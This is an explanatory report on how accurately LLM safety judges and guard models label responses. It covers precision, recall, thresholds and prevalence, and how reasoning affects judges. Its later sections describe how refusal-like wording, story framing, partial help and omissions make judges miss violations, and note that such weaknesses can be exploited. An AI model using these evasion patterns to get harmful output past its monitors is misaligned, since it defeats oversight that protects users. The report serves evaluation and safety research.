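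The scores also exclude outputs that the researchers could not convert into a label. NemoGuard produced 625 of these. A live system would need to give each one a default label, and if that default were "safe", the system could miss more unsafe responses.

### Judges that flag too much

#### Refusals that discuss the topic

Lin and colleagues tested a judge that was fine-tuned, like those on C-SafeQA, but made the opposite error. Their paper, *SARSteer*, describes a defence for models that accept speech as input. To measure how often harmful requests succeeded, they used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that the developers of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, had fine-tuned on human judgments.

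Annotators labelled 500 responses from five models, some generated with the defence on and some with it off. They did not know which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on, or how the judge had labelled it. The judge found 183 of 186 violations and wrongly flagged 43 safe responses, so its precision was 81% and its recall was 98%.

In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused, then added harmless material on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous, how to prevent the harm, or what legal alternatives existed. According to Lin and colleagues, the judge flagged these responses because of their topic rather than what they said about it.

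This consistent error can affect comparisons as well as totals, because a defence that works by producing more refusals may also produce more of the responses that this judge wrongly flags. Lin and colleagues argue that their results therefore understate the benefit of the defence, if anything. This is plausible, but their confusion matrix combines responses with and without the defence. Separate false positive rates for the two groups would test the claim directly.

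#### An office assistant with a memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied whether an AI assistant becomes less safe as it stores more past correspondence. For example, it might mention one patient's records in a reply to another patient. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, judge the replies using a long prompt that defined several types of violation. A human annotator then assessed 855 pairs of replies. Each pair answered the same email, once with the assistant's memory and once without.

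The judge found 175 of 177 violations in the replies written with memory, but it also flagged 112 safe replies. Its precision was 69% and its recall was 95% on replies written without memory.

The researchers were mainly interested in violations caused by memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the judge flagged the reply with memory and passed the one without it, and there was evidence that the unsafe content came from memory. This label had a recall of 100%, but the annotator confirmed only 81 of the 161 cases, a precision of 50%. A result that depends on several automated decisions can be less precise than any one of them.

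Precision varied across the three sets of emails. It was 90% on real emails from the energy company Enron, 67% on synthetic emails from a medical practice, and 47% on synthetic emails from a university registrar's office. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the lower precision on the synthetic emails to the judge flagging normal professional practice. The prompt may also have contributed. It had a place for a list of potential violations, and the two synthetic datasets came with such lists, which could have made the judge more likely to flag violations.

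The researchers sorted all 159 disagreements between the judge and the annotator by cause. In 78, the judge labelled a standard workflow as a violation. In 31, it cited information that did not appear in the reply. In 26, it treated a person's own data as someone else's. For instance, when a student asked about his graduation status and the assistant answered from his own records, the judge labelled this a breach of confidentiality.

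#### Operating rules for a booking assistant

Mishra and colleagues found the lowest precision in the table. They were training a model to act as a customer and provoke a flight-booking assistant into breaking its operator's rules. Ordinary code checked 16 of the 20 rules. The other four told the assistant to mention premium options, suggest a return flight, get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and never reveal internal pricing codes. A prompted language model helped judge these four, which seemed to require understanding the conversation.

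Two of the paper's authors labelled 208 decisions on these four rules and disagreed on one. On the other 207, the judge found 38 of the 42 violations and wrongly flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases. Its recall was 90% (95% interval 78% to 96%) and its precision was 24% (18% to 31%). The judge's flags carried little information, since flagging every case would have given 20% precision and 100% recall.

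Precision also varied by rule, from 65% for mentioning premium options to 18% for pricing codes, 12% for return flights and 0% for confirmation. The assistant mostly searched for flights and rarely made or changed a booking, so it had few opportunities to break the confirmation rule, but the judge still reported violations of it.

Two of the four rules are about selling rather than safety, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well judges label harmful content. But the confirmation and privacy rules are closer to ordinary safety policies, and precision was poor on both.

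Before the human check, the researchers had tested only the judge's consistency. Repeated calls on 50 conversations gave the same label more than 90% of the time. This test could not detect an error that the judge made every time.

The judge's flags were also part of the training reward, so its errors affected what the customer model learned. With one training method, flagged confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a check written in code confirmed none of them. When the researchers scored all 20 rules with code, the best customer models covered 55% of the rules instead of 60%, and the rankings of methods did not change.

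#### How common are these errors?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also found over-flagging, in a judge of responses to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. On 383 human-labelled responses, the judge had a precision of 53% and a recall of 98%. It put the rate of successful attacks at 55%, compared with 30% by human labels.

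High precision does not rule out over-flagging either. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of harmful replies from AI counsellors, a judge had a precision of 79% to 94% and a recall of 92% to 95%, depending on which expert labels the researchers used. Yet agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that most of the replies were harmful and that the judge wrongly flagged many of the few safe ones. When nearly all replies are harmful, a judge that flags every reply also has high precision.

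### Evidence on other judges

Many of the judges above are small or old by the standards of late 2026. There is less evidence on stronger judges, and it is also mixed.

The GPT-5.2 judge that Wang and colleagues used labelled too many responses as full compliance. Their setup may have made the task harder than necessary because it gave the judge each response without the earlier turns of the conversation.

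The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its evaluator on 600 responses from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. False alarms were rare, but the evaluator missed 33% of the violations in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. People then re-examined every response on which the evaluator and the human label disagreed, without seeing the earlier labels. This can correct human mistakes that had counted against the evaluator, but it can't find violations that both the person and the evaluator missed, so the true miss rates could be higher.

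*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as its judge. Two of its authors labelled 200 responses without seeing which model or training method had produced them. They disagreed with the judge on 14, and in 13 of those the judge had missed a violation. Agreement was 93%, but recall can't be calculated without the total number of violations. With 13 missed, recall would be 87% if there were 100 violations and 68% if there were 40.

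The paper argues that these misses make its reported improvement conservative. If a judge has the same recall for every training method, it lowers all the measured violation rates by the same proportion. With a recall of 67% and no false alarms, true rates of 20% and 10% would appear as 13.4% and 6.7%. The better method would still have the lower rate, but the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 6.7. The argument fails if the judge's recall is lower for one method than for another.

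Published error rates also need care because authors do not always divide by the same total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how the time frame and language of a request affect safety, checked its judge on 270 responses. It reports a precision of 94.4% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is the judge's 26 misses divided by all 270 responses rather than by the number of violations. The judge also raised 10 false alarms, so a precision of 94.4% implies about 169 correct flags. It therefore missed 26 of about 195 violations, or 13%, rather than the 1 in 10 that the paper states.

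Lin and colleagues also divide misses by all responses, giving their judge's false negative rate as 3 in 500. As a share of violations, it is 3 in 186, which is still very low. Dividing by all responses understates the miss rate more when violations are rarer. In the running example, the 33 misses are 3.3% of all 1,000 responses but 33% of the violations.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of judging 300 responses against the majority vote of three experts. The original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the violations. The HarmBench classifier missed 12.7% but wrongly flagged 26.8% of the safe responses. Llama-3-70B, a prompted model, did best overall, missing 5.5% and wrongly flagging 11.6%, and *JailbreakBench* recommended it as a judge. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they contradict the idea that prompted judges always have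 low recall.

### Why each judge needs its own measurement

Whether a judge is fine-tuned or prompted does not predict whether it will flag too many responses or too few. The fine-tuned judges tested by Gao and by Lin and colleagues flagged too many. On C-SafeQA, four fine-tuned guards flagged fewer responses than there were violations, two flagged more, and Qwen3Guard flagged fewer or more depending on how the evaluator counted its disputed outputs. Gao's prompted models and GPT-4o-mini mostly missed violations, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the booking judge mostly raised false alarms.

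The question the judge is asked may matter more. A small model could easily answer "no" to Gao's question about compliance when the harm was not obvious. The office and booking judges had to decide whether ordinary business text broke a rule about permission, privacy or procedure. A judge that misunderstands the context of such a rule can find violations almost anywhere. None of these studies varied the question while keeping the model and responses the same, so this explanation is a guess.

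Anyone using a judge therefore has to measure both kinds of error for that particular judge, prompt, policy and type of response. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports recall and the false positive rate together for this reason. It also runs five of its six evaluators on the same underlying model, so that differences between grading methods do not simply reflect differences between models.

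A judge that overcounts violations overall may not overcount every kind. In the office study, Al-Tawaha and colleagues also compared the judge's categories with the annotator's. Overall, the judge flagged 287 replies when there were 177 violations. It counted 156 confidentiality violations where the annotator counted 62, but 15 inappropriate replies where the annotator counted 16. An evaluator who scaled every category down to correct for the overall excess would have reported only 9 inappropriate replies.

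## How can a judge be right when it flags a response and still miss a third of violations?

Precision, TP / (TP + FP), covers only the responses that a judge flags, so it does not count the violations that the judge misses. In the running example, 67 of the 71 flags were correct, so precision was 94%. If the model had produced 200 violations instead of 100, and the judge had still flagged the same 71 responses, it would have missed 133 violations. Precision would still have been 94%, but recall would have been 34% instead of 67%.

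An evaluator who has people check only the flagged responses can therefore measure precision but not recall, because the missed violations are among the 929 responses that nobody checked. *Balanced Accuracy* gives an extreme case, a judge that flagged 40 of 200 positive cases and raised no false alarms. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 20%.

### How a threshold trades misses for false alarms

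A judge may be good at telling violations from safe responses and still have low recall because it flags only responses with very high scores.

You can picture the judge's scores as two bell curves, one for safe responses and another, further to the right, for violations. The curves overlap because the judge scores some safe responses higher than some violations. The threshold is a vertical line, and the judge flags everything to the right of it. Violations to the left of the line are misses, and safe responses to the right are false alarms.

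If both curves have the same width, the judge's error rates determine how far apart their averages are. In the running example, 99.6% of safe responses score below the threshold, so the threshold is 2.62 standard deviations above the average safe response. Since 67% of violations score above the threshold, it is also 0.44 standard deviations below the average violation. The averages are therefore about 3.06 standard deviations apart, a wide separation.

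Moving the threshold changes the errors without changing the curves. The table shows what would happen to the 100 violations and 900 safe responses.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the average safe response) | Violations caught | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06 | 50 | 1 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 2.62 (the running example) | 67 | 4 | 0.4% | 94% |
| 2.21 | 80 | 12 | 1.3% | 87% |
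| 1.77 | 90 | 34 | 3.8% | 73% |
| 1.41 | 95 | 71 | 7.9% | 57% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every threshold. It plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The curve starts at 0% on both axes, where the judge flags nothing, and ends at 100% on both, where it flags everything. Random guessing would give a diagonal line.

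The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen safe response. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the formula is:

area = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 3.06, the area is about 0.985, so the judge ranks a violation above a safe response about 98.5% of the time. The area summarises performance across all thresholds, but the judge uses only one, and at that threshold it misses a third of the violations.

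*Balanced Accuracy* recommends choosing the threshold that maximises recall minus the false positive rate, a quantity called Youden's J. In this example, that threshold is halfway between the two averages. It would give a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 6%, but precision would be only 62%.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in judges that decide whether an agent completed its task. It ran six judging methods on GPT-5-mini and counted how many voted that the agent had succeeded. Requiring three votes gave precision of 90.0% and recall of 93.3%. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%, close to the running example. The positive class was success rather than a violation, but precision and recall are calculated the same way.

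When a judge is worse at telling violations from acceptable responses, raising its recall produces more false positives. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested three judging setups on clinical notes, some of which left out important facts. The setups detected 30%, 52% and 85% of the notes with verified omissions, but they also flagged 10%, 22% and 44% of the notes in which reviewers found none.

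The bell curves are a simplification in which most missed violations score just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would catch them. A real judge may score some violations as clearly safe, which could happen with the acrostics that the guard models mostly missed. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch those would also add many false alarms.

### Why precision depends on how common violations are

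Recall is calculated from violations alone, and the false positive rate from safe responses alone. Precision mixes the two groups, so it also depends on their relative sizes:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The next table applies the running example's error rates to 10,000 responses. The judge catches 67% of violations in every row.

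| Prevalence | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67 | 33 | 44 | 60% |
| 10% | 670 | 330 | 40 | 94% |
| 50% | 3,350 | 1,650 | 22 | 99% |

Researchers often enrich a test set, which means including a larger share of violations than the judge would see in use. This helps measure recall, since a random sample might contain only a handful of violations. But it also makes precision look better, because the judge has fewer safe responses to flag by mistake.

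The Qwen2.5-7B judge that Gao tested had 94% precision on a set where 45% of responses were violations. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 68% if 10% of responses were violations and 16% if 1% were. These figures are rough because they depend on only 3 false alarms.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven safety datasets into a benchmark with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless items and missed 34.5% of the harmful ones. Those rates imply a precision of about 93% on the benchmark, but it would be about 60% if 10% of items were harmful and 12% if 1% were. The items include user requests and general statements as well as model responses, so the figures don't measure only how well Llama Guard 3 labels responses, but they show that the pattern in the running example occurs in practice.

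A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision either. On Yang and colleagues' disguised queries, WildGuard flagged only 3.1% of safe responses, but its precision was 65% because it caught few violations and safe responses outnumbered them four to one. For plainly worded queries, where about 2% of responses were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of 13%. WildGuard's error rates would probably differ on those queries, though, since most of the judges disagreed with the reference labels less often there.

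Changes in prevalence can also make a threshold miss the precision it was chosen to reach. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on detecting reasoning errors, reports that an earlier analysis had matched several detectors to the same precision on training data. The detectors' precision no longer matched on test data when prevalence or scores changed, so their recalls were not comparable. In the paper's own analysis, every detector flagged the same number of items instead.

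### Thresholds that nobody chose

Even when an evaluator sets no threshold and only counts "yes" and "no" answers, the judge needs some amount of evidence before it answers "yes", and the wording of the rubric affects how much.

Telling the judge to flag a response "only if clearly harmful" discourages it from flagging doubtful cases, which moves the threshold to the right in the bell-curve picture. Telling it to "flag anything that may be harmful" moves the threshold to the left. Suppose these two wordings put the running example's judge at thresholds of 2.62 and 1.77. For the same 1,000 responses, with a true violation rate of 10%, the raw violation rate would be 7.1% with the strict wording and 12.4% with the broad one.

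Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the wording of a judge's prompt matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses from six models to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific and actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The prompts differed in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim separately or the response as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

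The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. The average range across the six models was 13.4 percentage points. Small differences in wording caused most of this variation, since even prompts with the same structure and framing differed by an average of 10.8 points. The third wording usually produced the highest rates, and Zhang suggests that it made the judge stricter about what counted as safe.

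Some results were less sensitive to wording. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points, and the judge found no harmful responses to harassment requests with any prompt. Rates for copyright requests, however, varied by 39.6 points. Wording probably matters most when many responses are borderline.

The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which prompt was most accurate. It also doesn't establish whether a new wording only moves the judge's threshold for flagging a response or also changes which responses the judge considers worst. If only the threshold moved, every response flagged under a stricter standard for harm would also be flagged under a broader one.

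Even the letters used for the answers can affect which errors a judge makes. Hu asked models to choose A to flag an item or B to leave it, then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the swap changed whether false alarms or misses were more common.

If a judge gives only a yes or no, the evaluator sees only one point on its ROC curve. The evaluator can't tell whether a missed violation was just below the threshold or far from it, or how many false alarms a lower threshold would add. The judge's probabilities would show this, but some providers hide them. Hu could not obtain them for GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model.

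Asking the judge how confident it is may not help. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, judges rated their confidence as high, medium or low, and chose "high" for 95% to 100% of their labels. With so little variation, a confidence threshold can't separate most of the labels from one another.

A judge can also be designed with an explicit threshold. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100. Developers can flag items that score at least 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate or 60 for loose, or they can use a small labelled sample to choose a cutoff. Choosing whether to count Qwen3Guard's disputed outputs as safe or unsafe also sets a threshold, but with only two options.

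### Judges that reason before they answer

Developers increasingly let judges write out their reasoning before giving a label. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, EACL 2026) found that this often raises accuracy but lowers recall when false alarms must be rare.

The researchers tested the models on two tasks. In safety detection, the models labelled user requests and model responses as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, they decided whether a supplied text supported an answer. The general models did both, while each fine-tuned model did only the task it was trained for. The researchers ran every model with and without reasoning, and used the probability it assigned to the "unsafe" or "fail" label as its score.

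They measured accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5. They also raised the threshold until no more than 1% of negative items were flagged, and measured recall at that threshold. The table gives some of the results, averaged over datasets.

| Model | Task | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives with reasoning | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
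| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Safety | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned | Hallucination | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, fine-tuned | Hallucination | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

The cause appears to be overconfidence. After reasoning, the models gave most items a score close to 0 or 1, including many items they labelled wrongly. To keep false positives at 1%, the threshold has to be above the scores of 99% of safe items. If several percent of safe items score almost 1, the threshold has to be even closer to 1, and most violations then fall below it.

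Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the score. One harmless request asked for a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. The judge's probability that the request was unsafe started at 9% and rose to 99% as its reasoning turned to scams and vulnerable people. On average, scores also rose during reasoning for the other safe items that the judges wrongly flagged.

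Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the default threshold rather than from better judgment. For the fine-tuned Llama judge, reasoning raised accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 but reduced the area under the ROC curve from 0.884 to 0.855, which means the judge became slightly worse at ranking unsafe items above safe ones.

In one exception, reasoning lowered the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy on safety. In another, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6% on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19. QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers in that set at the default threshold, which left few confident errors to limit recall.

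The researchers also told the judges to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. With a 90% requirement, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of user requests to a chatbot. Because the false positive rate was fixed, the instruction must have improved how the judge ranked the requests, not just changed any threshold it applied. Averaging the scores from the two modes, with and without reasoning, gave QwQ-32B its best average result on hallucination detection, a recall of 58.0%. On safety, averaging worked less well for Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 33.0% with the average and 36.1% without reasoning.

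*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same problem in a reasoning guard that reads both text and images. The guard gave 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Both studies used fairly small models, so they are weaker evidence about the strongest judges available in late 2026. The 1% limit is also more suitable for a filter that blocks users' requests than for a benchmark. At its default threshold, the fine-tuned Llama judge with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. An evaluator who used those default labels would have had more trouble with false alarms than the 13.8% recall suggests.

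### When low recall is acceptable

Low recall can be reasonable when a false alarm does serious harm. Suppose a company automatically suspends users whose conversations the judge flags, and each response in the running example comes from a different user's conversation. The company would wrongly suspend 4 people at the strict threshold of 2.62, compared with 34 at the threshold that reaches 90% recall.

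It can also be reasonable when people review every flag and have limited time. Raising recall to 90% would lengthen the queue from 71 responses to 124. Those 53 extra reviews would find 23 more violations, so a team with spare time might well accept them. If violations were ten times rarer, the same change would add about 33 false alarms for every 2 extra violations found.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) uses legitimate examples to set a classifier's threshold according to how many false alarms a team can tolerate. For an email classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, this lowered the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but also lowered recall by 6.3 percentage points. If 2% of 10,000 emails were harmful, reviewers would see about 314 fewer false alarms and the classifier would miss about 13 more harmful emails. The paper advises rejecting a classifier if its recall is unacceptable at the chosen false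 positive rate.

Hu gives a formula for comparing the costs of the two errors:

cost = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

The value λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. In the running example, lowering the threshold to reach 90% recall reduces the total harm from misses and false alarms if λ is greater than about 1.3. At 1% prevalence, λ has to be greater than about 14.

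The formula is useful only if λ is set sensibly. Hu found that when 5% or less of the content was harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost of the models compared, although it missed 54% of harmful items. If λ is 1 and prevalence is 5%, its cost is 0.12, while flagging nothing would cost 0.05. When violations are rare, treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm can make having no judge look like the best option.

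Low recall is a much bigger problem when the purpose is to estimate a violation rate. Each missed violation lowers the estimate unless a false alarm offsets it, and a high-precision judge raises few false alarms. To correct the estimate, the evaluator needs both the judge's miss rate and its false-alarm rate. If these rates are the same for two models, the judge also understates the difference between the models' violation rates, multiplying the true difference by Youden's J. J is 0.67 at the running example's threshold but would be 0.87 at the threshold halfway between the two averages.

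Low recall is also a problem when a developer uses the judge to clear a model for release. Suppose the model passes only if the judge finds no severe violations, and the test responses contain two. A judge with 67% recall would miss both about 11% of the time if its misses were independent, and 33% of the time if the violations were so alike that it would either catch both or miss both. Precision doesn't affect this risk, because the model passes only when the judge flags nothing.

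## What kinds of violations do judges miss?

Judges miss some kinds of violation more often than others, so the violations they catch don't represent the ones they miss. A judge is more likely to pass a response that gives only part of the forbidden help, reads like a refusal or a story, leaves out a necessary warning, or breaks a rule that differs from the ones the judge was trained on.

The best evidence for why a judge misses violations comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers change one feature of a response, such as its style, keep the harmful content the same, and check whether the judge's label changes. Finding a feature that the judge's mistakes have in common is weaker evidence, because violations that share one feature often share others, any of which could be the cause.

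### Partial help that the judge calls a deflection

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had Claude Opus 5 sort responses to harmful requests into three groups. A response "complied" if it gave the harmful help requested, even partially or with caveats. It "refused" if it declined and gave nothing usable. It "deflected" if it discussed the topic but gave the user nothing to act on, such as general information or a lecture. Only responses that complied counted as answers.

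Two annotators labelled 300 of the responses without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.95), but the judge agreed with them only moderately (0.60 and 0.63). The judge and the annotators gave nearly identical labels to refusals. Most of their disagreements were over responses that the judge labelled "deflected" and the annotators labelled "complied", so the judge undercounted violations.

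The judge and the annotators worked from the same definitions, so different rules can't explain this. The annotators' high agreement also suggests that the boundary was clear to them, whereas annotators in the *MUSE* study often disagreed about partial compliance. The judge may require more complete help than the annotators did before treating it as usable, or the caveats around the harmful part may have influenced it. Both explanations are conjecture, since Karne did not vary the completeness of the help or the caveats separately.

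The judge's recall is also unknown, because the paper reports kappa rather than the counts. Not all judges make this mistake. The GPT-5.2 judge in *MUSE* labelled too many responses as full compliance.

The effect of these misses depends on how an evaluator combines the labels. Karne took eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if the judge labelled at least one of them "complied". Suppose a judge has 67% recall and its misses are independent. If three of the eight responses are violations, the judge misses all three about 4% of the time, but if only one is a violation, the judge misses it 33% of the time. The undercount is therefore largest for requests that the model rarely answers.

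### Wording that resembles a refusal

A response can contain both a refusal and a violation. In Reynolds's pilot, for example, one response refused to reveal a secret while repeating it. Several experiments show that the wording of a refusal can make a judge overlook the violation.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. In one test, the two harmful responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version in nearly every pair. Most of the other judges also favoured it, but Command R tended to prefer the version without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

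In a second test, closer to real use, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added an apology to every response from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Combining the votes of several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

These judges chose between responses, so the results don't show how many violations a judge would miss when labelling responses one at a time. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, provide newer evidence from nine guard models that label single responses, including versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. They added refusal-like wording to harmful responses without removing the harmful content. As a control, they added neutral sentences instead.

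The researchers knew what data five of the guards were trained on. On a set of 282 harmful responses, refusal-like wording changed these guards' labels from harmful to harmless in 5% to 38% of cases, compared with 1% to 6% for the neutral sentences. The most affected guard caught 67% of the original responses, the same recall as the judge in the running example. With the added wording, its recall would fall to about 30% if no labels changed in the other direction.

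The training data may explain this. One dataset contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, and none were labeled harmful. In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were. A guard trained on such examples could learn that refusal wording means a response is harmless. The two guards trained on more varied safe responses changed their labels about as often with neutral sentences as with refusal-like wording.

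A controlled comparison supports the effect of the wording, but it did not test this explanation for it. Feng and colleagues did not train the same guard on both kinds of data, and the guards also differed in size and design.

The guards don't always mistake the whole response for a refusal, either. Five of the nine also give a separate label for whether the model refused. When the added wording changed one of these guards' harm labels, the refusal label also changed from "complied" to "refused" in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard.

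An ordinary accuracy test can hide this weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge could agree with people just by looking for apologies. In their study, the judges that agreed most with people were not always the least affected by apologies and other superficial features.

### Violations told as a story

The style of a response can have a similar effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 JailbreakBench responses, half of them harmful, as a list, a news report and a story. A human annotator relabelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for every story, so rewriting the responses as stories had not removed the harm.

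| Judge | Violations missed: original | Violations missed: story | Safe responses flagged: original | Safe responses flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer, but it flagged three more safe responses. The other styles had smaller effects, and lists slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

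Three of the judges flagged fewer safe responses as well as fewer harmful ones, as they would if the story style had raised their thresholds. The HarmBench classifier also seems to have become worse at telling harmful stories from safe ones. Its false alarms fell from 22% to 14%. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, raising the threshold enough to cause that drop would have increased its misses from 12% to about 19%, but they rose to 36%. This is a rough estimate because each group had only 50 responses.

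The experiment shows that style can cause misses, but not how many it causes in practice, because the researchers rewrote every response. If stories made up 10% of a model's violations, a 24-point increase in the miss rate for stories would lower overall recall by only 2.4 points. But if another model answered mostly in stories, the judge would make that model look safer than it was.

It is unclear how much surface wording affects the strongest judges of late 2026. None of these three studies tested them, and the guards in the newest study had at most 8 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues found that surface wording usually affected the smaller guard in a family more than the larger one, which suggests that size may help. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that larger general models were not consistently more robust.

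People can also exploit such weaknesses deliberately, and Eiras and colleagues found that some judges can then pass every harmful response.

### Harm caused by something missing

A response can violate a policy by leaving something out, even if it contains nothing false or forbidden. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct dose of a medicine but doesn't warn that the medicine is dangerous when taken with another drug the user has mentioned. If the policy requires that warning, the response is a violation.

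The most detailed evidence on such omissions comes from clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested how well judges find errors in a note about a medical consultation when they are also given the transcript. The researchers checked and repaired a set of notes, then made copies that each contained one error. They removed a fact, such as an allergy, from 293 copies and added or altered one in another 202.

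The researchers first measured how often a judge gave the faulty copy a lower score than the correct note. Guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model, reached 79% to 94% when the faulty copy added or altered a fact, but only 50% to 63% when it left one out. The researchers repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model and found the same gap.

In real use, a judge sees only one version of the note. When the researchers told one of the designs to check only whether the note's contents were correct, it flagged 9.6% of the notes with omissions and 8.9% of the complete notes. When they also told it to look for missing information, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%, so the added instruction mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds.

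The booking-assistant judge that Mishra and colleagues tested may have raised so many false alarms because three of its four rules required the assistant to do something, so the judge had to look for missing content. This kind of check can therefore produce many false alarms as well as misses.

#### Why a missing warning is harder to find

A false statement gives the judge a specific claim to check. If a note says that a patient has no allergies, the judge can search the transcript for allergies. If the note doesn't mention allergies, nothing in it prompts that search, so the judge has to work out everything the note should contain and then check for each item. Asking the judge "Is anything missing?" doesn't tell it which items to check.

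The researchers tested this explanation on 131 of the 293 notes with omissions by varying how much of the work the judge had to do. The percentages show how often the judge ranked the note with the omission below the complete one.

| Task given to the judge | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|
| Give the note one overall score | 57% |
| Give one overall score, with a list of facts from the transcript | 63% |
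| Give one overall score, with more room to reason | 67% |
| Say whether the note contains each fact on a similar list | 79% |

A list of facts helped, but checking each fact separately helped more. Extra reasoning improved the results for missing facts, but also for added and altered facts, so the gap remained. This comparison is good evidence that many of the misses happen because the task is open-ended.

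The paper also cites a more technical explanation. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each part of a text to other parts, and a gap has no text to relate. An earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, supports this explanation, since models recovered much of their lost performance when researchers put markers where text was missing. An evaluator can't add such markers to a real response without already knowing what is missing.

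#### How many omissions the best methods found

Even the two best methods missed most omissions. The first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked each one with a separate question. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. The second used a single prompt that gave the model more room to reason and told it to make and check its own list. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes.

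Both did better on omissions that the researchers had graded as critical, finding 40% and 59% of them. The single prompt found 53% of omissions when the fact was missing from the entire note, but only 7% when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Omissions of the second kind may matter less, since a careful reader could still find the fact.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each method's rule for flagging a note after seeing some of the results. The first method also resembles the process they used to build the benchmark, although they offer evidence that this does not explain its success.

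Missing warnings in chatbot responses may be even harder to find. In the clinical test, the transcript contained every fact the judge needed. A safety judge usually has no such source, so it must infer the necessary warnings from the policy, the request and its own knowledge. This is conjecture, since the study tested only clinical notes.

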